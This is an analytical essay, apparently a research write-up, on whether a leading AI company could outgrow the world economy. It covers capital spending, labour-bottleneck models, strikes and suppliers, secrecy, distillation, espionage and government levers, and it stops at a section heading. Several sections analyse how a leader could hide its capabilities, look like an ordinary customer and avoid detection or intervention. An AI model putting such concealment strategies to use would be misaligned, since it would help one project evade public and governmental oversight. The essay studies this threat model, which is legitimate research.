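Most of the money goes into data centres, which cannot build more data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Google spends about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. This spending could help a company monopolise frontier AI, the first step in Davidson's scenario, but for the second step it would have to buy steelworks, machine-tool factories and mines.

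Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. At that pace, annual spending doubles about every 14 months, which looks similar to the doubling times in the models. In the models, growth comes from machines building more machines, whereas these companies pay for it with profits from advertising, software and shopping, and increasingly with borrowed money. In the third quarter, all five companies except Microsoft spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in.

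Supply delays, as well as a lack of money, can limit how fast a company expands. Microsoft lowered its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, Fitzgerald reports.

Anthropic rents most of its computing power, so it owns much less physical capital than its spending suggests. According to EconoTimes, it expects to incur about half of its purchase commitments and leases, $451.6 billion, by the end of 2030. If a landlord or cloud provider ended a contract, Anthropic would lose the machines.

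Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives Anthropic's planned data-centre capacity as 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. Capacity more than triples from 2025 to 2026 but grows by only about 60% from 2027 to 2028. The world uses roughly 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average. If Anthropic's capacity kept growing by 60% a year after 2028, it would take almost twelve more years to reach that level.

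## How much human labour and cooperation would the leader need?

A company that set out to own more industry than everyone else would have to buy chips, steel and concrete from other firms, and hire people for the work its machines could not do. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999, revised 2001), Hanson argues that people who predict dramatic technological change tend to overlook this dependence. He suggests that people imagine autarkic (self-sufficient) factories and space colonies because human minds evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they needed. Modern wealth comes from a worldwide division of labour, in which each region specialises and buys its other goods from elsewhere, even when transport is expensive.

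One of Hanson's examples is a "local singularity", in which a small group makes advances that help it make further advances, until it is big enough to take over everything. He doubted this because each part of the world economy relies on progress in the others. Designing smaller chips keeps getting harder, for instance, but a richer world can spend more on the problem. When regions were isolated in the past, the smaller ones grew more slowly. A group that cut itself off would still become more capable, but he expected groups that kept trading to stay far ahead.

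Hanson also explained why a breakthrough in one part of production may achieve less than expected. When he wrote, manufacturing accounted for about 15% of GDP, and the physical capital used in manufacturing accounted for only about 5% of GDP. Nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, might make that equipment very cheap. Making manufacturing as a whole cheap would also require automating quality control, waste management and error recovery, which needed far better AI than anyone had at the time. This part of the argument is weaker against a project with AGI, which would have the AI needed to automate those tasks.

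### Making instead of buying

Hanson reposted parts of the essay in November 2008, during a debate with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had just described, in *Total Nano Domination*, how a group might escape its dependence on others. He contrasted a company that writes better software with one that owns an advanced nanofactory. The software company still buys its chips from Intel and its electricity from a utility, so it cannot use its own improvements to make either of them cheaper. The nanofactory can build solar cells and more nanofactories, so its owner keeps the benefit of every improvement and can reinvest it at once. Yudkowsky expected AI to strengthen this effect, because an AI that improves itself takes over research as well as production.

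He did not think self-sufficiency had to arrive all at once. A factory might make 99% of its own parts and still need one expensive chip from outside. In Davidson's example, a company grows from $1 trillion of physical capital to $512 trillion in nine months. If it made 99% of the new capital itself, it would still have to buy about $5.1 trillion of parts, half of them in the final month. If it made 90%, it would have to buy $51 trillion of parts, or about 40% of what the world produces in a year. When only a few factories make the missing parts, their output limits how fast the company can grow.

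Hanson answered that more automation need not mean more local production. Different groups might each automate one part of the process and ship their products to one another. Yudkowsky pointed out that a typical computer does its own hard calculations instead of sending them to distant specialised processors, although sending data costs almost nothing. He granted that this proved nothing, and Hanson replied that both industries had probably adapted well to present conditions, and that nobody knew which way those conditions would change.

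Trade is most valuable when the other side knows something you don't, so a large enough lead in AI would make trade less valuable to the leader. But the leader would need time to rediscover what its suppliers know, and its lead might last only months. A reader's comment on *Selections from my 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky"*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests a way round this. A company like Google can buy from the whole world and keep its best inventions to itself, giving up only the money it could have made by selling them. Kokotajlo's route through trade is similar, and it avoids most of Hanson's objection only while other people are willing to keep selling to the company.

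### Why a few human tasks can hold back everything else

If robots build houses a hundred times as fast but the same few electricians have to wire them, a town will soon get finished houses only as fast as the electricians can work. A simple formula describes such an economy:

Y = 1 / (0.9/A + 0.1/H)

Y is output, A is the input to automated tasks and H is the input to tasks that only people can do. Everything starts at 1. If H stays at 1 while A grows, the results are:

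| Automated input (A) | Output (Y) | Share of income earned by automated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 47% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 8% |
| Unlimited | 10 | 0% |

The first tenfold increase in A raises output 5.3 times, but the next less than doubles it. Output can never pass 10, because 0.1/H stays in the formula however large A becomes.

The last column assumes competitive markets, where abundant things become cheap. Someone who owned all the machines would earn 0.9 at the start, 2.5 when A is 10 and 0.76 when A is 100. A leader could therefore produce a vast quantity of machine-made goods and still account for much less than half the value of world output. A monopolist could hold back supply to keep prices up. The leader might also care more about physical power than about income. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that energy use, chip production and military strength could all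 grow explosively even if human tasks limited measured output.

The cap depends on how much of the work needs people and how easily other things can replace that work. If f is the human share and σ is the elasticity of substitution, with σ below 1, output can rise at most

(1/f)^(σ/(1−σ))

times. The formula above has an f of 0.1 and a σ of 0.5. Other values give very different caps:

| Human share | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 | σ = 2/3 |
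|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 20 | 400 |
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

These caps assume that H stays fixed. If everyone who used to do the automated 90% of the work moves to the remaining 10%, H rises to 10, and that row's middle cap rises from 10 to 100.

A single company can also raise H by hiring. If the human share is 10% and σ is 0.5, each person it employs on the remaining tasks could support 100 times as much output as an average worker does today. To match everyone else's output, the company would need one in 101 of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers, or about 36 million people. It would need about 210 million if the human share were 25%, and only about 360,000 if it were 1%. These figures assume unlimited machines and rivals without comparable AI. For a company that starts small, the leftover tasks are therefore mainly a recruitment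 problem, whose size depends heavily on how many tasks are left.

### Is the human share small enough?

Erdil and Besiroglu concluded in 2023 that such bottlenecks probably would not prevent explosive growth, which they define as more than 30% a year. They cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States. Even if that elasticity were only 1/3 and people still had to do a quarter of all tasks, output could rise eightfold once workers had moved from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. That rise would amount to 30% growth a year only if it happened within about eight years.

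Erdil and Besiroglu considered several reasons why people might keep some tasks. Customers may prefer a human teacher or therapist, just as they pay to watch human chess players even though computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu thought this preference was very unlikely to block explosive growth. They took the difficulty of automating physical work more seriously, but still thought it unlikely to block such growth. They also thought it unlikely that the need for people to supervise AI they cannot fully trust would do so, but allowed that explosive growth could plausibly fail if supervision left a quarter of the work to people and σ were about 1/3. A cautious leader could face this limit even if its machines were able to do every task.

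Their calculation also assumes unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks. If AI contributed only nine times today's input, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run perhaps 100 million human-equivalent workers, far fewer than the number of people already working.

Jones and Tonetti are more pessimistic, mainly because they use a σ of 0.3. They calculate that if AI did all the cognitive work that now accounts for a third of GDP, and did it infinitely well, output would rise by only 18%. With a σ of 0.5 it would rise by 50%, and with 0.75 it would more than triple. The calculation assumes that nobody changes jobs, so it leaves out any gain from office workers moving into the work that remains. If people always had to do 5% of tasks, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people got better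 at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Their examples include rewiring a renovated building, negotiating a delicate business deal and running a kindergarten class. A company building steelworks would need people for the first two, but it would not have to run kindergartens itself.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model spreads innovation across all tasks, when in practice inventors would have the strongest incentive to work on whatever was holding back production. AI might also act as additional labour, or make people better at the tasks they keep. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than modelling them. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to a talk by Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest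 scenario Jones considered. This is mainly because the blogger expects automation to happen sooner.

Other models differ in their assumptions about automation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that some physical tasks are essential to unlimited growth. If computing power is limited, people keep those tasks when automating them costs too much. If it is unlimited, people keep essential work only if at least one essential task cannot be automated with any amount of computing. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

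How fast a leader automates may therefore matter more than how many tasks still need people at any one moment. With a σ of 0.5, halving the human share every year doubles the cap on output every year, so output could keep doubling while people were still essential. That pace would be enough for a company that doubles its capital annually. A company trying to double every month would have to automate half of its remaining human work, or double its workforce, every month.

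### People working under AI direction

Before robots can do most physical work, AI could direct the people who do it. In a note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar describe this as the first stage of an industrial explosion. Workers would wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, and AI would monitor their movements and give each worker specific advice in real time. It could also use the recordings to improve whole factories, and it could coordinate large numbers of people on complicated projects. This stage needs better software but no advanced robots, so it could begin before fully automated factories exist.

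Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold, from three sources:

| Source | Gain | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | In two studies, workers three standard deviations above the mean produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average |
| Better-run firms | About 3 times | Firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average |
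| More manual workers | About 2 times | A guess at how many people would move from cognitive to manual work |

The product is 12, which they round to about ten. They are uncertain about the size of all three gains. The first two are based on measured differences between workers and between firms, but nobody has shown that AI instruction could bring everyone up to the level of the best.

Critics object that the first estimate assumes workers' output follows a bell curve, in which almost nobody is more than twice as good as average. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, AI could achieve much more by teaching everyone to work as they do. Defenders reply that studies of manual work usually find something close to a bell curve, and that very unequal output is more common in elite knowledge work. But these studies can miss part of a worker's value, such as their effect on a team's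 morale.

The tenfold estimate could also be too high. Well-run firms may be productive partly because they attract the best workers, so multiplying the first two gains may count some of the improvement twice. Steel and chemical plants already run day and night, so better instructions would add little without more equipment and raw materials. And many people who lose office jobs may prefer retirement or unemployment benefits to factory work.

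Even the full tenfold gain would happen only once, and it equals about 3.3 of the 8.6 doublings that the company in Davidson's example needs. The leader would also have to employ the workers itself to keep most of the gain. If it sold the directing software to other firms, which employ nearly everyone, their output would rise too. The main benefit might be that a well-directed workforce could build the first generation of automated factories sooner.

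### How far has automation come?

Machines may already do most of the tasks in American private business. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share done by machines rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. The share left to people fell from 67% to 19%, halving about once every forty years. A company that needed that share to halve every year would have to automate forty times as fast. The estimate is rough because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to work out which tasks had been automated and when.

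This pace fits the economists' expectation of slow adoption, and it suggests that a leader could not count on other firms to reorganise quickly around its AI. A leader that built its own factories might move faster, because it could design the work around AI from the start. But it would have to recruit, train and equip its workers without an existing firm's help.

Robots already weld and paint in car plants, and carmakers have run trials of humanoid robots. But a robot has to be extremely reliable to take over a whole job. If a job had twenty steps and the robot succeeded at each one 95% of the time, it would finish the job without an error only about 36% of the time. A factory would then need people, or much better robots, to deal with the mistakes. Hanson's list of what a self-sufficient factory would have to automate also included recovery from errors.

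In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate cognitive work before physical work, partly because office work leaves documents that AI can learn from, whereas data on physical tasks are expensive to collect. They also cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs recently fell by 40% a year, a pace that would halve them in about 16 months. Goldman Sachs had forecast a fall of 15% to 20% a year.

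### When could people refuse?

The discussion so far has assumed that the leader only needs to find enough people and pay them. But some people might refuse to help for any pay the leader is likely to offer, because they object to the project or fear what it will do with its power. No one has tested such a refusal against a project with AGI, so the bottleneck formula can give only a rough idea of when it would matter.

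Automation makes the remaining workers more powerful. Losing half of the human input, H, reduces output by 9% when A is 1 but by 48% when A is 100, because human work then limits how much the machines can produce. If H falls to zero, output stops. Strikes could therefore have their greatest effect shortly before the last human tasks are automated.

A strike also does more damage when growth is fast. If the leader's capital doubles every month, a strike that halts growth for one month leaves it with half as much capital at the end of its lead. In Davidson's example, it would finish with $256 trillion instead of $512 trillion, and would no longer own more than everyone else. If its capital doubles once a year, the same strike reduces its final capital by about 6%.

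For the same reason, the leader could afford to offer workers a lot of money to end a strike. Paying a million essential workers $100,000 each for one month would cost $100 billion, a tenth of the company's starting capital in the example. Any one worker who refused would lose that money but hardly slow the project, so a strike would need a union or some other way to keep workers together. Workers who expected the project to replace them might hold out for shares in it, which would leave the leader with less of the new industry.

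Robots could eventually make strikes pointless. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour, or in three weeks if strikers won $60 an hour. But robots take time to build, however good the return, so a strike can still hold up a company unless it already has spare robots.

Boycotts would matter most early on, while the leader still depended on sales to pay for chips and factories. They would also be easiest to organise while its lead was small, because customers could switch to an equally good model from another company. If the leader's model were far better, customers would lose much more by boycotting it, and any firm that kept buying would gain an advantage over those that stopped. Once the leader could build its own machines from its own materials, losing customers would hardly slow it down.

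Local communities can also refuse to host data centres, power plants or mines. The company may win over residents who worry about noise, water or electricity bills by paying compensation or building its own power supply, but it is less likely to persuade those who oppose the project itself. If only one town refuses, the company can build elsewhere after some delay. It would have a much bigger problem if communities with suitable land and power refused together, or if a community that refused controlled a mineral deposit or grid connection the company could not replace.

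The hardest refusal to overcome might come from the only supplier of something essential, because one firm can stop selling without organising millions of people. The leader could offer a higher price, try to buy the supplier or develop a substitute, but the substitute might not be ready before the leader loses its advantage. A supplier that expected the leader to make it worthless afterwards would have little reason to accept even a very high price.

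Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2008 about whether suppliers should expect this. Hanson warned against treating new technology as a "total tech war", in which each side refuses to trade or share because it believes the other wants complete victory. He argued that if enough people believe in such a war, they bring it about. He hoped companies would instead seek ordinary profits and accept depending on one another. Yudkowsky objected to the phrase and replied that some technologies give one participant the option of taking over, whatever anyone believes. He thought sharing could probably keep rivals level in nanotechnology, but doubted that it could in AI.

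A supplier who agreed with Hanson would probably keep selling to the leader, but one who agreed with Yudkowsky might stop as soon as the leader's intentions became clear. So the leader would have good reason to look like an ordinary customer for as long as it could.

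## Could secrecy keep rivals from catching up?

A leader that wants to look like an ordinary customer has to hide how good its best AI is and what it plans to build with it. It also has to keep other companies from learning how to make equally good AI. Technological diffusion, the spread of know-how from a leader to everyone else, has so far been quick in AI. To slow it down, a project would have to guard several kinds of secret, which leak in different ways:

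| Secret | How it usually gets out |
|---|---|
| That something can be done | The owner announces it, sells it or shows it to investors |
| The idea behind it | Researchers publish papers, give talks or change jobs |
| The detailed method | Staff take it to a new employer, someone steals documents, or rivals work it out for themselves |
| The weights (a model's trained parameters) | Someone copies the files, either by breaking in or by misusing authorised access |
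| The products | Customers train their own models on an AI's answers, or buy a machine and take it apart |

A model's weights are the easiest secret to copy, since a thief needs only the files. In February 2023 Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online. Anyone with enough chips can run a stolen model immediately. But the thief won't know how to train the next one, so the theft loses value as the leader builds better models.

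Employees who leave can take ideas and methods with them without copying any files. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce contracts that forbid people to join a competitor. Trade-secret law still applies, but courts would struggle to stop researchers from using what they remember about which experiments failed.

### How long was OpenAI alone with o1?

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. A chart in the announcement showed that its results improved as it used more computing power for thinking. OpenAI kept the weights and the training method secret and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. DeepSeek previewed a similar model 69 days later. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and a paper describing how it had trained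 the model.

Davidson thinks that announcing o1 was enough to make similar models much easier to reproduce. Before the announcement, training a model to think for longer was an expensive gamble. Afterwards, everyone knew that the approach worked and roughly how much extra computing power improved the results.

OpenAI had kept the idea to itself for longer than 130 days. Press reports of a secret reasoning project at the company appeared in November 2023, ten months before the announcement and 14 months before R1. A follower's delay is the time the leader waits before showing anything plus the time the follower then needs to copy it. Secrecy mainly lengthens the wait, which here lasted more than twice as long as the copying.

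### Learning from a model's answers

Anyone who can use a model can try to distil it by training another model on its answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes an early example. In November 2024, two months after o1 appeared, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that they had selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

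At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, ten billion tokens of answers would cost $200,000, roughly a thousandth of the price of a training run with 10^26 operations. But the follower still needs chips to train and run its own model, and a distilled model cannot do everything the original can. The Shanghai researchers also warned that developers who relied too heavily on distillation would have to wait for other people's breakthroughs. Distillation also requires access to the original model's answers, so a leader that used its best model only inside the company would be safe from this kind of copying.

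Governments disagree about how much distillation explains. In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with their government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

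The advisory is less convincing about R1. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1. DeepSeek may have used those for later versions. The list omits o1, the model R1 most resembled. DeepSeek may well have trained on answers from older models such as GPT-4o, but the advisory gives little reason to think DeepSeek learned o1's method from o1's answers.

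American officials raised the issue of distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to an American official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The same month, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026).

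The American official also told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said it was one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. No measurement backs either view. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the American models' answers, and only the Chinese companies could report that comparison for their own models.

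To make distillation harder, the NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find and subtly alter the answers their AIs give to suspected distillers. Customers suspected by mistake would also get altered answers. A company that wants to sell its AI widely can therefore make copying slower and more expensive, but probably can't prevent it.

### Could a leader get further ahead by hoarding?

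Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a project could lengthen its lead by keeping its discoveries to itself, even if it did only a small part of the world's research. In his model, every project can use its own discoveries and everything that others publish.

Suppose all AI projects together make 100 discoveries a month. The leader makes ten and the follower eight, and both keep theirs secret, while everyone else publishes the remaining 82. Each can use its own discoveries and the published ones, so after a year the leader has 1,104 and the follower 1,080. The gap grows by two a month, although the leader does only a tenth of the research. If each discovery also makes further research faster, the gap grows faster too.

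Kokotajlo gave two reasons why hoarding might work when AI is advancing quickly. He expected people to leak and spy only a little more than they do now, even if progress ran 10 to 100 times as fast as in the industrial revolution, so a leader would get much further between leaks. He also thought a project could survive for years without selling anything. DeepMind, for example, was then losing something like a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept covering the losses.

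In the comments, Christiano questioned the assumption that a hoarder gets everyone else's discoveries for free, because companies mostly pay to use each other's private technology. Suppose the other companies in the example stop publishing and trade among themselves. After a year, each of them can use 1,080 discoveries, while a leader that refuses to trade has only its own 120. The leader could try to buy the rest, but it would have less money than companies that sell their technology. Christiano also thought AI progress came mostly from computing power, energy, data and other software, rather than from insights that a few people could hide.

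Kokotajlo conceded part of this. If AI made the economy grow very fast, investors who could afford to fund the leading project one year might not be able to a few years later, unless the project had been selling something in the meantime. He saw two ways around this. One, which another commenter had pointed out, was to sell the use of a technology without explaining it, as Google does with its search engine. The other was for a government to tax the whole economy, including the leader's competitors, to pay for a project that sold nothing.

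He also argued that a single company can keep secrets from the world more easily than the world can keep secrets from it, because somebody in a large coalition will always leak or sell them. Christiano doubted that this advantage would make up for the lost trade. On these arguments, a state programme has a better chance of hoarding successfully than a company does, because only the state can replace lost sales with taxes.

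### Would copying speed up as well?

In 2025, Davidson expected a lot of diffusion by default, because the workers, factories and raw materials that AI needs are spread around the world. If American companies have the best AI, they will earn the most by selling it everywhere, including to German manufacturers, whose workers will follow the AI's instructions to build new robots in German factories. Those robots will then build the next generation in Germany. Each sale benefits an American firm but reduces the United States' lead, so Davidson thinks the government would have to block many profitable sales to preserve that lead.

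Kokotajlo replied that people will keep copying at a human pace. By the time German engineers take apart an advanced robot and learn to make it, the leader will be selling something better. He expected spying to become much harder too. Once AIs do the research, hardly any people will know the important secrets, and a foreign government can't place a human spy among AIs in a data centre. He thought a leader could stop its AIs from leaking far more easily than it could stop an entire industry of people, and that its better AI would help it resist cyberattacks.

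Davidson agreed that there would be less spying and hacking, but he suspected that these account for only a small part of diffusion. He thought OpenAI selling o1 and publishing about it mattered more. He also saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying, since someone who copies starts with clues. It turned out that Davidson was assuming the followers had AI of their own, while Kokotajlo was assuming they had nothing comparable.

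Suppose engineers need two years to copy a new machine that stays competitive for five, so copying it is worthwhile. If AI makes the leader's progress 100 times as fast, each machine is out of date after about 18 days. Engineers without AI still need two years to copy it, and engineers whose AI makes them ten times as fast need about ten weeks. To finish in time, they have to work at least 40 times as fast as before. In this example, a follower can keep up if its AI speeds up copying at least 40% as much as the leader's AI speeds up invention.

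The AI companies at the top of the public rankings are so close that a follower would easily pass that test today. In a software intelligence explosion, a few months could make a much larger difference. Davidson estimated that a six-month lead might then be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much smarter. He accepted that copying could well be too slow in that case. But he still expected the others to get roughly equal AI once the explosion ended, which would give them time to catch up if building the new industry took many years. Kokotajlo expected the leader to have more than half of the useful economy by then. Their estimates of how fast factories can multiply therefore matter as much as their views on secrecy.

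A follower might also rent the leader's AI and use it to copy the leader's machines. Davidson noted that a monopolist could forbid this, but that competing sellers would be less likely to, especially if other firms had developed the machines.

### The arrest at OpenAI

In 2026, people at the leading AI companies still know many secrets that a competitor or a foreign government would want. The data centre Kokotajlo describes, where no human holds such secrets, does not exist yet.

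On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device hidden behind a television in one of its conference rooms. Nine days later, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a single charge of intercepting or attempting to intercept oral communications. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI has seen no sign that he improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

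The engineer pleaded not guilty in November, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Prosecutors say that the Saudi government paid for one-way tickets to take his wife and child out of the United States, and that a member of the Saudi military later rebooked the tickets. His lawyers answer that the military member is a relative by marriage and that the engineer's wife left because of a visa problem. The engineer is not charged with working for a government, and the complaint contains no explanation of what he wanted to do with any recordings.

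A microphone in a room where executives meet could pick up what the company's unreleased models can do, which research directions look promising and when the next release will come. These secrets are at the top of the table, and a rival with its own researchers and chips could act on them quickly. A microphone can't pick up weights or source code.

OpenAI found the device within days and used its own models to work out where it came from, which somewhat supports Kokotajlo's view that better AI will help the leader protect itself. But one case is not enough to judge how well the companies guard their secrets, because successful spies are rarely prosecuted.

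### Cotton machines and atomic bombs

Britain tried for more than a century to keep its industrial methods at home. From 1718 the law punished people who recruited skilled artisans to work abroad, and from 1774 Parliament banned the export of one kind of textile machinery after another. Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 and lifted the remaining restrictions on exporting machinery in 1843.

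The bans did not stop people from memorizing the designs and using them abroad. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island, 21 years after Richard Arkwright patented his version in England. Francis Cabot Lowell toured British mills from 1810 to 1812 and then had a power loom built in Massachusetts from what he remembered.

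Even so, Maddison's estimates show Britain's share of world output rising until about 1870, almost half a century after artisans became free to leave. Secrecy therefore can't have been the main reason Britain stayed ahead. Other countries had to train mechanics, find capital and build industries before they could make full use of what they had learned.

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, kept its secrets much more strictly, and the Soviet Union still caught up in four years. *Are you really in a race?* attributes this speed to espionage on an immense scale and mentions an American estimate that the Soviets would need a decade. If they would have needed that long without spies, espionage saved them about six years. Nobody can check this, and the estimate may have been too high.

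Silence can also be a clue to a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI companies similarly "go quiet", and their rivals would surely notice.

The Soviet Union took about as long to build an atomic bomb as the United States had, even though its spies had stolen American plans and it already knew a bomb was possible. President Roosevelt approved the American programme in October 1941, and the first test followed in July 1945, three years and nine months later. The Soviets began their crash programme in August 1945 and tested a bomb in August 1949, four years later. They took that long largely because they first had to find uranium and build reactors.

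A follower in AI is in a much better position, because it already has data centres and can try a stolen method the week it gets it. Four years is therefore a poor guide to how long an AI method will stay exclusive, but a better one for new kinds of factories, which a rival would still have to build after obtaining the plans.

### What does secrecy cost?

A project that hides its AI gives up the money it could have earned from it. Anthropic had operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If it stopped selling its models and kept spending at that rate, investors would have to provide $70 billion a year. Not having to serve customers would reduce that amount, but it would still be far more than the roughly $1 billion DeepMind was losing when Kokotajlo used it as an example.

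The leader can avoid most of this cost by selling its second-best model. A company whose AI is four months ahead of anything its rivals sell can keep each new model to itself for almost four months and still offer the best product on the market. If it waits longer, customers start to leave for better models. Commercial secrecy therefore costs a company less the longer its lead, and a company only a few weeks ahead can hardly afford it.

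A company also learns nothing from customers about a model it keeps hidden, so the model adds little to Sytsma's development flywheel. If only the company's own researchers use the model, the company gains experience from a narrow range of work. That experience might be enough for AI research, but it would be less useful for running steelworks or building power plants, which the leader would eventually have to do.

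Investors want to see what they are paying for. The leader could demonstrate its best model privately, but more people would learn that the capability exists with each demonstration. A company that sells shares to the public also has to publish a lot about its finances and risks, as Anthropic did when it filed for its stock market listing.

Rivals who can't see what a project is doing may also overestimate its progress. In the late 1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and the United States rushed to build its own. *Are you really in a race?* recounts that by 1961 the Soviets had only four, while the United States had about forty. Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting about missiles he did not have. A secretive leading AI project could provoke the same kind of race even without boasting, and its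 rivals would then spend more and share more with one another.

### What outsiders can still see

Chips and electricity are hard to hide. A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. Power companies, chip makers, builders and local officials all have to know about it, and anyone can photograph it from above.

The work the chips do is much easier to conceal. A training run of 10^26 operations spread over three months needs about 32,000 H100 chips, which would use roughly 45 megawatts including cooling. Anthropic planned to have five gigawatts of capacity in 2026, so the run would take up less than 1% of it. An observer who knew exactly how much electricity the company used could not tell whether it was training a secret model or answering customers' questions.

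Spending is a weaker sign of a secret AGI project than it used to be. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), Levin and Maas considered how outsiders might detect a secret crash programme to build AGI. They noted that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of American GDP in their most expensive year, and thought private companies could not afford an AGI project on that scale. Today 0.4% of American GDP is about $128 billion, and Amazon alone expects to spend $220 billion on capital investment this year. A government could hide a very large programme among spending of that size, particularly if it paid private companies to do the work.

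Levin and Maas also suggested watching how laboratories and governments behave. A laboratory that suddenly seeks much more money may have found a use for it, and a government that starts putting unexplained funds into private AI companies may believe that AGI is within reach. They expected a secret national programme to cause at least persistent rumours. A rival could learn from such signs that something was going on, and perhaps when to start worrying, but not how to build the same AI.

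### Which secrets could last?

A company could probably conceal a new capability for several months if only its own researchers used it. OpenAI kept its work on reasoning models largely secret for about a year, although there were rumours. The secret ends when the company sells the capability or uses it on a scale that others notice.

Leads from secret ideas and methods have lasted for months after the first public demonstration. If AIs take over the research and the leader shows nothing publicly, such a lead could last a year or more, because rivals would have neither former employees to hire nor its models' answers to train on. Rivals might still find the method independently as their own AI improves. This longer estimate rests on Kokotajlo's reasoning rather than on evidence, because nobody has yet observed research involving so few people.

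A project could keep its model's weights secret for years. OpenAI has never released o1's weights, but keeping them secret stopped protecting its lead once DeepSeek had trained a comparable model. New machines could also give the leader an advantage for years. Competitors could buy and dismantle them, but would still need suitable factories to make their own.

How long a company would have to protect its lead to outgrow the world economy depends on how fast its industry grows. If its physical capital doubled every month, as in Davidson's example, it would need about nine months. That is possible, but it is longer than OpenAI kept its lead after showing o1 to the public. If the capital doubled every year, the company would need more than eight years, and no important AI method has stayed exclusive for nearly that long.

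## Could the leader's own government block or delay it?

Even a company that could outgrow everyone else in nine months would need its own government not to intervene during that time, and governments can act much faster than that. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department that led it to switch off its two most advanced models for every customer in the world.

The leading AI companies are American, so American law matters most here. A leader would probably keep its best model for its own laboratories and factories, where many legal powers hardly reach:

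| Lever | What it can stop | How fast it works | Does it reach models used only inside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access before release | A launch, if the company cooperates | Up to 30 days' wait per model | Only if the company volunteers them |
| Export controls | Use by foreigners, at home or abroad | Hours | Partly, through foreign staff |
| Licensing | Whatever Congress decides to cover | Months or years to pass a law | Yes, if the law covers them |
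| Antitrust | Takeovers, exclusive deals, abuse of a monopoly | Months for a takeover, years for a monopoly case | Hardly |
| Permits | New data centres, power plants and factories | At once, because builders need approval first | Yes, if they need new buildings |
| Sector rules | Sales in medicine, law and other regulated fields | At once, where rules already exist | No |
| Emergency powers | Almost anything, including the company's independence | Days | Yes |

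### What the United States did in 2026

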